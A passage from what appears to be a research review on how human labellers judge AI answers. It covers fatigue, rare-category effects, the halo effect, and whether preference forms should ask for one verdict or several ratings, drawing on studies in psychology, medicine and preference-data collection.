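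*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people widen a category when clear cases become rare. Participants judged whether dots were blue or purple, and as blue dots became less common, they began to call purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals, and warning people about the effect did not prevent it. A labeller who rarely sees clear cases should therefore mark too many examples and have low precision.

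The two effects can occur together because they involve different cases. People who stop looking carefully can miss a tool in a suitcase, even though it is unmistakable once seen. A purplish dot is in plain view, and people only have to decide whether it counts as blue. Brief activities in a video and faint sirens in a recording are easy to miss, like the tool, while "could lead to harm" is more a matter of judgement, like the dot's colour. In a long AI answer, a bored labeller could overlook a dangerous sentence near the end and also mark a harmless joke as harmful.

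In both the video and the vaccine experiments, labellers who saw only a few categories ticked more boxes than those who saw the full list, and with lower precision. This seems to favour concept change over the low-prevalence effect. But people with long lists also overlook things for other reasons, and those extra misses could hide a low-prevalence effect among people with short lists.

The extra ticks also don't prove that any labeller's idea of a category widened. Concept change develops as clear cases become scarcer, whereas an urge to tick something would be present from the start. The video and vaccine comparisons use totals for whole jobs, so they can't separate these explanations. Rarity also can't explain why precision was much lower when vaccine concerns were grouped at random than when related concerns were grouped together, because both groupings used the same passages and categories,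 and true cases were equally rare overall.

Recall and precision rose when Sigurdsson's team planted questions with known "yes" answers. This fits both effects, since more frequent positives should make people search longer and remind them what a clear case looks like. Planting known cases is therefore a sensible precaution for a team that has to label one rare category at a time, even though it takes extra time.

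### Separating fatigue from practice and order

Few studies assign people to a scheme at random and also measure fatigue over time. Comparing early labels with late ones isn't enough to isolate the effect of fatigue. In Kern's block layouts, for instance, labellers marked fewer tweets as offensive when that category came second, but by then they had also practised, answered a different question and read every tweet once.

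A better experiment would randomly assign people to the holistic form, successive screens or separate blocks, and have everyone label for the same length of time at the same hourly pay. Each person would get the examples and the categories in a different random order, so that hard cases don't cluster at the end. Experts would check the reference labels beforehand, so the researchers could measure precision and recall instead of relying on agreement.

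The most useful addition would be a break. After an hour, half of the people in each group, again chosen at random, would rest for 20 minutes while the others carried on. The two halves would then have had the same practice but different amounts of rest. Suppose recall is 70% in the opening minutes and, in the first batch after the break, 76% for rested labellers and 68% for those who kept going. If the break restores people fully and they forget nothing, fatigue has lowered recall by eight points and practice has raised it by six. Without the break, the researchers would have seen only a two-point drop and might have concluded that fatigue hardly mattered.

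The experiment should also include both common and rare categories. If false ticks become more frequent during the session only when true cases are rare, labellers are probably widening the category. If false ticks are as frequent in the first few minutes as they are later, labellers more likely feel an urge to tick something.

Detecting a difference in fatigue between schemes takes more people than detecting fatigue itself. Suppose fatigue lowers recall by eight points under one scheme and not at all under another, and each person judges 20 true cases after the break. If 3% of the variation is between people, as in the tweet experiments, a study would need about 310 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, roughly a third of the number Kern and colleagues recruited.

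## Do ratings of separate qualities stay separate when one person gives them all?

When one person rates four qualities of an answer, all four ratings can reflect the same overall opinion. Suppose a labeller rates the rice answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, safety and brevity. She likes its crisp, confident sentence and gives it a 5 for brevity, which it deserves. If her good impression also raises her correctness score, the team will think the answer is more accurate than she would have judged it if she had considered only correctness.

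Thorndike (1920) noticed that raters tend to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling colours their judgement of particular qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a name that goes back to his paper, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. Some of his evidence came from the army, where superiors rated officers for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character. They had emphatic instructions to estimate each quality independently of the others.

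When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets on several qualities, the ratings tended to rise and fall together. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, repeats Thorndike's figures for this judge. Scores for intelligence had a correlation of 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In other raters' scores, physique had correlations of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

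Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". The evenness is also suspicious, because one would expect intelligence to correlate more strongly with leadership than with physique. A general liking for some cadets would raise all the correlations together. Thorndike expected ratings of flying ability, a very specialised skill, to have a correlation of no more than about 0.40 with ratings of general ability as an officer, but the average was 0.67.

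### How can anyone tell halo from qualities that go together?

High correlations do not prove that raters made a mistake. Intelligent officers may really lead better. Correlated ratings of AI answers are ambiguous too, because an answer with a wrong fact is more likely to be harmful. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, call the real correlation between qualities "true halo" and the influence of a general impression on specific ratings "halo error".

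In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found four measures of halo in 1970s research. The first is the correlation between the ratings, the second is the number of underlying factors needed to account for them, and the third is how widely one rater's scores for one person vary across the qualities. The fourth is whether particular raters favour particular people on every quality. The first three can't separate true halo from halo error, because a person who is good at everything should get similar scores. The fourth is also only a rough guide, since raters may have seen different sides of the same person.

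Even knowing the true correlation between two qualities isn't enough to detect a halo. In an invented case, the true correlation is 0.6 and half of the variation in each rating is random error, which weakens the correlation between the ratings to 0.3. If a halo then raises it to 0.5, a researcher who compares 0.5 with 0.6 will conclude that there was a "negative halo", meaning that the ratings were less correlated than the qualities themselves. Several studies reported negative halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed data from two of them and supported the explanation that inaccurate rating can hide a real halo.

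The correlation between ratings of two qualities may also reveal little about the true correlation between the qualities. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations differed widely, but only extreme differences in those correlations produced reliable differences in the correlations between ratings. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, add that halo measures agree poorly with one another and are unrelated to accuracy. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and consequences of halo error*, suggested that applied researchers stop using such measures to judge ratings.

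A better test is an experiment that changes one quality and leaves the others alone. In a well-known example, students watched a videotaped interview with a college instructor who was warm in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version found his appearance and accent more irritating, though he was the same man with the same accent. They believed these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the features seem irritating. Asking labellers whether an overall impression affected their ratings is therefore a poor test.

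Saal and colleagues also report a distinction between two kinds of halo. In the weak kind, a labeller relies on her general impression because she lacks information. If she doesn't know how long cooked rice keeps, she may trust a confident answer, and letting her look up the facts should help. In the strong kind, the impression changes her judgement even though she has all the information she needs. A team could test for this by correcting only the storage time in the rice answer. If the rating for brevity goes up, something other than brevity has influenced it.

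The layout of the form can add to the problem. According to Saal and colleagues, two researchers reported in 1949 that the correlation between ratings of two traits varied with the distance between them on the form. They called this proximity error. Randomising the order of the questions spreads the error across different pairs but does not remove it, since some questions will always be next to each other.

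### Rating one quality at a time or five at once

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, compared a per-item scheme with a holistic one. They collected 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles written for a job application on the crowdsourcing site Lancers. Other workers then rated the texts from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In the per-item scheme, each task asked for one rating of one text, and the researchers released the tasks for each quality on a different day. In the holistic scheme, all five questions appeared together in random order.

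The researchers obtained 100 ratings for every text and quality under each scheme, except for holistic ratings of reviews, where they obtained 74. They paid 2 cents for a single rating and 5 cents for all five, so rating all five separately cost twice as much.

| | Reviews, one at a time | Reviews, all together | Profiles, one at a time | Profiles, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
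| Variance across qualities | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Variance across texts | 0.947 | 0.744 | 1.019 | 0.907 |

The second row shows the variance among the scores one worker gave the same text for different qualities. It fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles when workers gave all the ratings together, which is what a halo effect would produce. The average rating hardly changed, so workers did not become more generous.

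Some of the drop arises simply because workers with all five questions chose 3 and 4 more often, and avoiding extreme scores reduces every kind of variation. The third row shows that a worker's scores for the same quality also varied less from text to text, by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. If avoiding extremes reduces variance across texts and across qualities by the same proportion, it accounts for roughly half of the drop across qualities in reviews and two-fifths in profiles.

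The separate days may explain more of the difference between the scores. A worker who rated coherence on Monday and readability on Tuesday may have been stricter on one of those days, which would make the two scores differ for reasons unrelated to the text. Ratings from a single sitting don't have this variation. Ito and Kashima could have measured it by asking some workers to rate the same quality on two days, but they did not.

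The researchers also did not assign workers to the schemes at random. One scheme ran entirely before the other, and the paper is inconsistent about which came first. Many people took part in both, including 262 of the 589 who rated profiles, so practice could have affected the comparison. The significance tests also don't account for the same people rating many texts, so they overstate the certainty of the results.

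The list of qualities may also have strengthened the halo. One of the five questions asked for an overall verdict, so workers using the holistic form had a reason to form a general impression while they were still rating coherence and style. Without that question, the other ratings might differ more. Together, the results are good evidence that people give more similar ratings when they rate several qualities at once, but the size of the halo remains uncertain.

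### Can a statistical correction recover the separate qualities?

Ito and Kashima tried to correct the holistic ratings afterwards. They started with a model in which the expected rating of a text for quality *m* is

*t* + *q*ₘ + *b* + *c*ₘ

Here *t* is the general quality of the text, *q*ₘ is how much better or worse the text is on quality *m*, *b* is the worker's generosity, and *c*ₘ allows for qualities that everyone scores high or low. The rest of the rating is random noise. This model has no halo, because a worker's error on one quality is independent of their error on another.

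To add one, the researchers replaced *t* + *b* with an "impression", a number specific to one worker and one text. It equals *t* + *b* on average, but a higher or lower impression raises or lowers all five of that worker's ratings for that text. If one person scores a review unusually high on everything, the program can attribute this to a single good impression instead of treating the five ratings as separate evidence.

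A second change gives the noise the same variance for every quality. It is meant to capture the tendency to give similar scores, but it is a weaker description of a halo because five ratings can have equally large errors in different directions.

The researchers tested the models with ratings from 5 to 10 workers. They took the average of 100 separate ratings as the true quality and measured how well each model ranked the texts. With both changes, the model ranked the general quality of reviews better than the starting model did for every number of workers. With 10 workers, its rank correlation with the true quality was 0.60, compared with 0.31 for the starting model. On profiles, it did better at five of the six worker counts.

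The correction was much less successful at recovering the separate qualities than at recovering one general score, although the separate qualities are usually the reason for asking several questions. Each kind of text had 30 comparisons, one for each combination of quality and number of workers. The model with both changes beat the starting model in 21 comparisons for reviews but only 10 for profiles. The version with only the impression did better, beating it in 26 for reviews and 17 for profiles.

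The results are also erratic. On reviews, the starting model's correlation for general quality was 0.64 with seven workers and 0.31 with ten, although more ratings should have helped. Ito and Kashima compare only their own models, so a plain average of the ratings might have done as well. They also treat the separate ratings as correct, though they acknowledge that a general impression can influence those ratings too. The test therefore measures how well a model can predict one scheme's results from the other's.

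### When is a complete reading worth the halo?

Four people who each rate four qualities produce 16 ratings, while four people who each rate one quality produce only four. A team limited to four readings has to decide whether the extra ratings are worth having if a halo distorts them. That depends on whether the raters share the same halo, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a team wants the average of four equally important qualities. Each rating has an independent random error with variance 1. A halo adds another error, with variance 0.25, that is the same for every quality one person rates in one answer.

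The first case assumes that each person has a halo unrelated to anyone else's, even when they rate only one quality. One person's average over four qualities then has an error variance of 1/4 + 0.25 = 0.5, because averaging reduces the random errors but not the halo. Averaging over four such people reduces the variance to 0.5/4 = 0.125. If the four people rate one quality each, every rating has an error variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the average has an error variance of 1.25/4 = 0.3125.

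Now assume instead that everyone who rates all four qualities has the same halo, perhaps because they all admire fluent writing, and that people who rate only one quality have none. Four complete readings have an error variance of 1/16 + 0.25 = 0.3125, because averaging does not reduce the shared halo. Four single ratings have an error variance of 1/4 = 0.25.

| Assumption | Four people rate all four qualities | Four people rate one quality each |
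|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a private halo | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Only people who rate all four have a halo, and they share it | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

Which of the two schemes is better depends on which assumption holds, and the difference grows with the budget. With 40 readings and a shared halo, the complete readings would still have an error variance of 0.256, compared with 0.025 for the single ratings.

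For a team that needs a separate score for each quality, having everyone rate everything can be better even with a shared halo. With four readings, the correctness score has an error variance of 1/4 + 0.25 = 0.5 if everyone rates every quality, but 1 if only one person rates correctness. The complete readings are better because they give each quality four ratings instead of one, and they remain better up to 12 readings. The halo affects the average of the four qualities more than the separate scores because it pushes all four in the same direction, so their errors cannot cancel.

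Both assumptions are extreme, and real halos are probably partly private and partly shared. They may also do more than shift all the scores by the same amount. The workers in Ito and Kashima's study gave each text more uniform scores, which an equal shift would not have caused. To look for a shared halo, a team can have a large group use each scheme on the same examples and compare the average scores. Private halos largely disappear when the scores of 50 or 100 people are averaged. If the averages for different qualities are still more alike under the holistic scheme, the halo is shared.

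### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

A shared halo also makes the labels look better than they are. Suppose the real correctness of a set of AI answers has a variance of 1, and each labeller's random error also has a variance of 1. Two labellers' scores then correlate at 1/2 = 0.50 with each other, and each labeller's scores correlate at 1/√2 = 0.71 with real correctness.

Adding a shared halo with a variance of 0.25, unrelated to correctness, raises the correlation between the labellers to 1.25/2.25 = 0.56 but lowers the correlation with the truth to 1/√2.25 = 0.67. The labellers agree more because they now make some of the same mistakes. A private halo of the same variance would reduce accuracy just as much but lower the correlation between labellers to 0.44, so a team checking agreement would have some warning.

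Consistency within one person's ratings is even less trustworthy. Any halo, whether private to one rater or shared by several, makes the scores for related questions rise and fall together more closely. Questionnaire designers often treat a high figure for this consistency as a sign of a reliable scale.

### Checklists and overall judgements in medicine

Medical schools have a similar choice when an examiner watches a trainee insert a breathing tube or treat a simulated patient. The examiner can use a checklist or a global rating scale. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization* explains that a checklist records whether the trainee took each observable step, while a global scale records graded ratings of either the whole performance or broad aspects of it. A "global" score is therefore sometimes an overall verdict and sometimes the average of several ratings.

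A systematic review of 45 simulation studies published up to early 2013 compared the two.

| | Checklist | Global rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between questions on one form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between different tasks | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed about equally well on both kinds of score, though simple questions about what happened might seem easier to agree on. The two correlated at 0.76, so they often ranked trainees similarly.

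The consistency of 0.92 between questions is weak evidence for global scales, because a halo would produce it. Consistency across tasks is better evidence for them. If a different examiner watches each task, one examiner's halo cannot make a trainee's scores alike across tasks, so the higher consistency of global scales may reflect real competence. A shared halo could still produce it, for instance if a confident manner impresses every examiner. The uncertainty ranges for consistency across tasks also overlap, from 0.56 to 0.77 for checklists and from 0.73 to 0.85 for global scales.

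Experts may prefer an overall judgement because a checklist can leave out what they know. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* repeats the common criticism that checklists reward thoroughness instead of competence. A novice who goes through every step badly can get the same ticks as an expert, so the study added a scale for qualities such as coordination and timing. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* notes that each task needs its own checklist, which makes checklists more work to prepare.

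*Assessing the assessment in emergency care training* (2014) found especially poor agreement between raters who used a checklist to assess 144 residents on an emergency-care course. Agreement was only 0.30 on whether the resident had done a step correctly and 0.39 on whether the step was timely. Both questions call for judgement, so putting them on a checklist did not make the answers objective.

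In the same study, the raters also scored the residents on nine competencies and gave a single global score, and the two correlated at 0.85. Either the nine ratings followed a general impression or the global score was a fair summary of them, and the correlation can't show which. A written knowledge test is a limited outside check, because a resident can know what to do and still do it badly. Scores on the test correlated at 0.27 with the global score, 0.24 with the nine ratings and 0.14 with the checklist. The first two are practically equal, so asking nine questions instead of one did not bring the ratings closer to the test.

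These findings are about trained clinicians, who know what a good performance looks like. They support letting such experts give an overall verdict, perhaps alongside a short list of critical steps. They are much weaker evidence about crowd workers, whose general impression of a medical answer may depend mostly on how well it is written.

### Essays and exam scripts

Essay examiners have argued about the same trade-off. In a review of 75 studies, *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby concluded that written scoring guides make marking more reliable, especially if they are analytic, deal with the specific topic and come with examples or training, but do not by themselves make the marks valid. The same examiner usually gives all the sub-scores for an essay after one reading, so a halo effect can occur in which elegant sentences raise the mark for argument. If most examiners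 like elegant sentences, their marks will be reliable but partly wrong.

In exams with several questions, an examiner can easily reduce this effect by marking the first question in every script before starting on the second. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes making this change in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). When he read each student's essays one after another, a good first essay made him give the student the benefit of the doubt on the next. After he switched to marking one question at a time and kept the earlier marks out of sight, the same student's marks differed more, and he felt less confident in his marking. He concluded that the earlier consistency had been false.

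This is one person's account, and it includes no independent measure of whether the new marks were more accurate. But it shows that examiners might resist the change because a better procedure can feel worse to them.

The method adds little reading in an exam because each question has its own answer, which the examiner reads once either way. A rater would have to reread the rice answer for each quality, because all four depend on the same sentence. The method can also cause a contrast effect like the one with the tweets, since a fair answer may look weak after several excellent ones.

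### When an earlier impression helps

An impression that carries over from one judgement to the next can contain real information. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) tested this in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, using recordings of 28 people answering personal questions, such as what they felt most grateful for. The researchers cut the answers into 2,574 clips averaging about 12 seconds. Eight workers rated each clip for how excited and how positive the speaker sounded. One group heard clips from different speakers in random order, and the other heard all the clips from one answer in sequence. Both groups gave the same two ratings after every clip and could not go back, so the experiment changed the order of the clips but not the number of categories on the form.

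| Lower figures mean closer agreement | Random order | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers on excitement | 1.55 | 1.62 |
| Agreement between workers on positivity | 1.07 | 1.14 |

Workers who heard the clips in sequence agreed less with one another, but their average ratings were closer to the speakers' own reports of how they had felt. For excitement, the average distance from the speaker's report fell from 2.03 to 1.96 in recordings made during the exam period and from 1.82 to 1.67 in those made afterwards. For positivity, it fell from 1.20 to 1.14 in the exam-period recordings and from 1.20 to 1.12 in the later ones. Hearing the earlier clips lets a worker learn how a speaker normally sounds, but people may use that knowledge differently, which would explain why agreement fell.

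The improvement is small, and part of it may come from the speakers reporting their feelings once per answer rather than once per clip. A worker who has heard most of an answer may rate the latest clip partly by the answer's general mood, which brings the rating closer to the speaker's report even if that clip sounded different. Jaiswal and colleagues could have tested this by collecting a report for each clip, though stopping speakers every 12 seconds would have disturbed the emotions under study.

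Random order may still suit a team whose program will process only one clip at a time. When the researchers trained such programs, the error in predicting positivity was 1.13 with labels from clips played in random order and 1.20 with labels from clips played in sequence. The workers who heard the clips in sequence had used information that the program did not have.

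## Should a comparison of two AI answers ask for one verdict or several?

When a labeller compares two AI answers, one striking quality can affect how she judges the rest, whether the form asks for one verdict or five. But the forms differ in how much of her judgement they record, as the two answers about cooked rice show. The short answer gives a wrong and risky storage time of two weeks. The long one gives the right number of days but has a lot of padding, and neither mentions the freezer.

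### Four forms for the same pair

The simplest form asks which answer is better. Most careful labellers would choose the long one, and the form would record only that choice. Some forms also ask how much better it is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes preference data from the chip maker NVIDIA. Labellers chose among six grades, ranging from "the first answer is much better" to "the second answer is much better". They could not choose a tie, but a seventh option covered pairs in which both answers were too bad to rank.

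Those labellers first rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better answer and wrote down their reasons. A labeller might give the short rice answer 1 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and the long one 4 and 5. The ratings would show that the long answer won because of its accuracy and in spite of its length. They also show whether both answers were excellent or both were poor. But a five-point scale misses small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, NVIDIA's labellers still had a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

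In a third form, the annotator compares the two answers separately on each quality. The long answer wins on correctness and safety, the short one wins on brevity, and they tie on completeness. This form doesn't record how well either answer does on a quality, so the tie on completeness looks the same as it would if both answers had covered the freezer. It also doesn't record an overall winner unless the annotator is also asked to pick one.

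Labellers can also mark faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had workers answer yes or no for each of ten faults, such as factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A more detailed form would have labellers highlight the faulty words. In the short rice answer they would highlight "two weeks", so a developer could see exactly what went wrong. They couldn't highlight the missing advice about the freezer, so the form would need a separate box for omissions. With fault marking alone, two answers without faults also look equal even if one is much more useful.

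### The case for a single verdict

A single verdict takes one click and lets the labeller consider qualities that separate questions might miss. If the long rice answer talks down to the user, for example, she can count that against it, even though none of the questions about correctness, completeness, safety or brevity covers it.

An annotator who gives a single verdict can also decide how much each quality matters in each case. Padding hardly counts against an answer that prevents food poisoning, but it could be the deciding factor between two correct answers. A fixed set of weights, applied afterwards to separate judgements, won't suit every request.

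The same freedom creates disagreement between labellers. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) models a person's judgement as a weighted sum of everything they observe, with weights that differ from person to person. Suppose two labellers agree that the long rice answer is two points better on correctness and three points worse on brevity. One gives correctness a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, so the long answer wins by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. The other weighs them equally, so the short answer wins by 0.5.

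A team can narrow this freedom with instructions. NVIDIA's labellers had to put following the user's request first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to favour the higher priority in any trade-off. Their verdicts therefore reflect the company's priorities as well as their own. Even so, they agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. (This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

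The agreement figure rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair, then dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged out to a tie. Any filter that removes disagreement will raise agreement, and this one may have removed verdicts from careful people who weighed the qualities differently, as well as some careless ones. The attribute ratings could help to tell these cases apart, but a team that collected only verdicts would have to guess.

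### Do people reward style over accuracy?

The main argument for separate questions is that a single verdict may depend on the wrong things. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers to score 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, while a different group marked which of ten faults each text had. Most of the texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. The researchers estimated that refusals took the most points off the overall score, and that factual errors and misrepresentations of the request took off far fewer.

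Factual errors may matter more to people than this suggests. Workers agreed less about them than about any other fault (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, against 0.94 for refusals), and random mistakes in the marks make a fault seem to lower the score less than it does. The statistical method, Lasso regression, also pulls every estimate towards zero, especially for rare faults. In its usual form, with the setting the researchers chose, a fault found in 1% of texts would get no weight unless it lowered the score by about a full point. Harmful content got no weight, but it was so rare in these texts that the result can't show whether people mind it.

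Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested the same suspicion with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited by hand any version that lacked its intended flaws. One version with major errors included ten cups of coffee a day in its advice for coping with stress. The 377 crowd workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. Twenty "experts", people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of these.

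Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows how many points each flaw lowered the rating, compared with a correct answer of about 100 words.

| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only about 50 words long | 121 | 133 | 386 |
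| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 | 711 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 |

Being short lowered an answer's rating from the crowd nearly twice as much as having major errors did. A 100-word answer with major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 58% of the time under the crowd's ratings, but the correct short answer would win 69% of the time under the experts'. The experts' figures are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, but a gap of 270 points is hard to attribute to chance.

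The crowd workers may have been rushing as well as favoring long answers. The form made them wait 20 seconds before submitting, but most people need longer than that to read two 100-word answers. The experts took about two minutes per comparison.

A vote for the long rice answer is therefore hard to interpret, because that answer is also the correct one. A separate question about correctness should help, if people answer it based on the facts.

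### Did separate questions help?

Wu and Aji then had judges assess accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4's judgements improved significantly, particularly on factual accuracy, but crowd workers showed no significant improvement.

GPT-4 had an unfair advantage, since it had also written most of the text. But the difference makes sense even without that advantage. A question about accuracy reminds the judge to consider the facts, which may be enough if the judge already knows them. A worker who doesn't know how long rice keeps has to look it up, and an extra question on the form doesn't make her do so. However, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that language models judging research ideas also respond to writing style, even when the content stays the same.

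Hosking and colleagues found that general impressions also affected the separate fault marks. As a check on attention, they sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither fault depends on the request, and workers had been told to judge facts regardless of it. The researchers suspect that workers quickly decided the answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors, which would be a halo effect.

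In a further experiment, the researchers had language models answer in an assertive or a hesitant tone. The researchers marked 300 examples for each fault and compared their marks with the workers'. Workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Workers reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

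The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew which effect they were looking for, but the experiment is good evidence that asking about facts separately does not stop tone from influencing how workers judge them. The confident "two weeks" in the short rice answer is the kind of error these workers tended to miss. NVIDIA told its labellers to search the internet when they were unsure about a fact. A team that wants reliable labels for correctness will probably gain more from enforcing that rule than from adding questions.

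### Comparing two examples or rating one

If a team wants several judgements, it can ask annotators to compare the answers on each quality or to rate each answer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried both on 150 Chinese paintings, with the same 15 experts and five qualities: brushwork, colouring, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert judged the 50 paintings in one category, such as landscapes. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, choosing a winner or a tie for each quality.

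The experts' rankings were more alike when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the paintings identically, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Part of this gap comes from the amount of data, because each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one set of ratings. Converting the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs gives a fairer test. Chance-corrected agreement was still higher for the comparisons, at 0.373, than for the ratings, at 0.306.

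The model of Narimanzadeh and colleagues suggests that people who agree on how good a painting is may still disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. Comparing two paintings doesn't require them to agree on what each score means, but it can't remove differences in how they weigh brushwork against composition when they judge overall quality. Zhao and colleagues give such differences as one reason for asking about several qualities.

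Comparing two paintings once took experts less time than rating both would. They spent 108 hours on 9,180 comparisons, or about 42 seconds each, and 7 hours on 750 sets of ratings, or about 34 seconds each. Rating both paintings in a pair would therefore take about 67 seconds. The comparisons took more time in total because each painting was compared with many others in order to rank them all. A developer who only needs to know which of two AI answers is better doesn't need those extra comparisons.

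The gain from comparison was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for colouring. This suggests using comparisons for the vaguest questions, where people are least likely to share a scale. The result doesn't show whether one verdict is better than several, because both forms asked about all five qualities together. The experts had also seen every painting before the comparisons, which may have made them more consistent.

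Comparisons may have a similar advantage over fault marking. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues (2025), in which people who judged machine translations agreed more when they saw two side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

### Why predicting a verdict doesn't explain it

If separate questions always led to the same result as an overall verdict, a team might conclude that it could drop one or the other. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) came close to finding this with recorded speech in *SpeechCritic*. Japanese listeners heard an English sentence and two Japanese versions of it, and chose the better version overall. On the same page, they then compared the versions on five qualities: the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and technical faults. They could choose a tie on these qualities but not overall.

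Three listeners judged most pairs. For each quality, the researchers subtracted the votes for one version from the votes for the other and divided by the number of listeners. They added the five results with equal weight. The total predicted the majority's overall choice for 93.0% of 302 pairs. It did so for 82.6% of 293 pairs in Spanish, where listeners agreed less.

The listeners gave their verdict before they judged these five qualities, so the verdict may have influenced some of the separate answers. A person who has just chosen version A may lean towards A on timing and emotion too, either from a halo effect or to appear consistent. We therefore can't conclude from these answers that listeners chose a version because it was better on the five qualities.

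A hypothetical example shows how easily this could produce the same figure. In the Japanese test set, about 55% of the judgements on separate qualities were ties, so about seven of the 15 answers for a typical pair (three listeners and five qualities) would favour one version or the other. Suppose each of those seven independently has a 75% chance of matching the majority's overall verdict, whatever the recording sounds like. A majority of the seven will then match the verdict 93% of the time, so the qualities predict the verdict as well as they did in the study, even though they don't explain it.

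If one version tends to win on every quality, almost any set of positive weights will pick the same winner, so the success of equal weights doesn't show that listeners valued the qualities equally. Huo and colleagues say their result doesn't establish that the weighted qualities caused the overall choice, or that the list of qualities is complete.

Neither order of questions keeps both the verdict and the separate answers independent. NVIDIA's labellers rated each answer on five qualities before giving a verdict, and the gap between the two helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of their preference. But people who rate a list of qualities first may base the verdict on that list and ignore other qualities they would have noticed. Asking for the verdict first avoids this, but the verdict may then influence the separate answers.

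As with the halo effect, the better test is to change one quality and leave the rest alone, for instance by adding a click to one of the recordings. It would also help to have different people give the verdict and the separate answers, as Hosking and colleagues did. One person's impression then couldn't influence both, although an impression that most people share still could.

### What labellers write about their reasons

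Wang and colleagues collected people's explanations of their verdicts, which might seem a more direct way to learn what caused them. The explanations averaged about 100 words, and the researchers analysed 6,618 of them, one for each pair. They used a language model to judge whether each explanation discussed a given quality.

| Quality | Share of explanations that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness or understanding | 77.5% |
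| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |

Only 5.9% mentioned qualities that Wang and colleagues classed as stylistic, such as being friendly, entertaining or persuasive. They take this as a sign that their instructions led labellers to focus on substance.

That conclusion depends partly on what counts as style. In the same analysis, 38.0% of explanations discussed how well written an answer was and 13.5% discussed its structure, but the researchers counted neither as style. Only 16.0% discussed how truthful the answers were. The much higher figure for correctness also includes remarks about missing information.

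Labellers also wrote their explanations after reading a list of official priorities and rating a set of attributes. A labeller who has just read that correctness outranks clarity, and has rated both, is likely to mention correctness whether or not it decided her verdict. Some remarks about length may come from another rule, which told labellers to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. People can also be wrong about their own reasons, like the students who wrongly thought they disliked an instructor because of his accent.

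Written reasons are still useful for checking a verdict. If a labeller prefers the short rice answer because "two weeks is correct", a reviewer can spot the mistake. Without that reason, the verdict would look like a legitimate preference for brevity.

### The price of a separate reading

Asking each question in a separate pass is as slow for long answers as it is for long videos, because annotators have to reread the answers each time. If a pair of answers takes 200 seconds to read and each question takes 5 seconds to answer, five questions take 225 seconds on one form and 1,025 seconds in separate passes.

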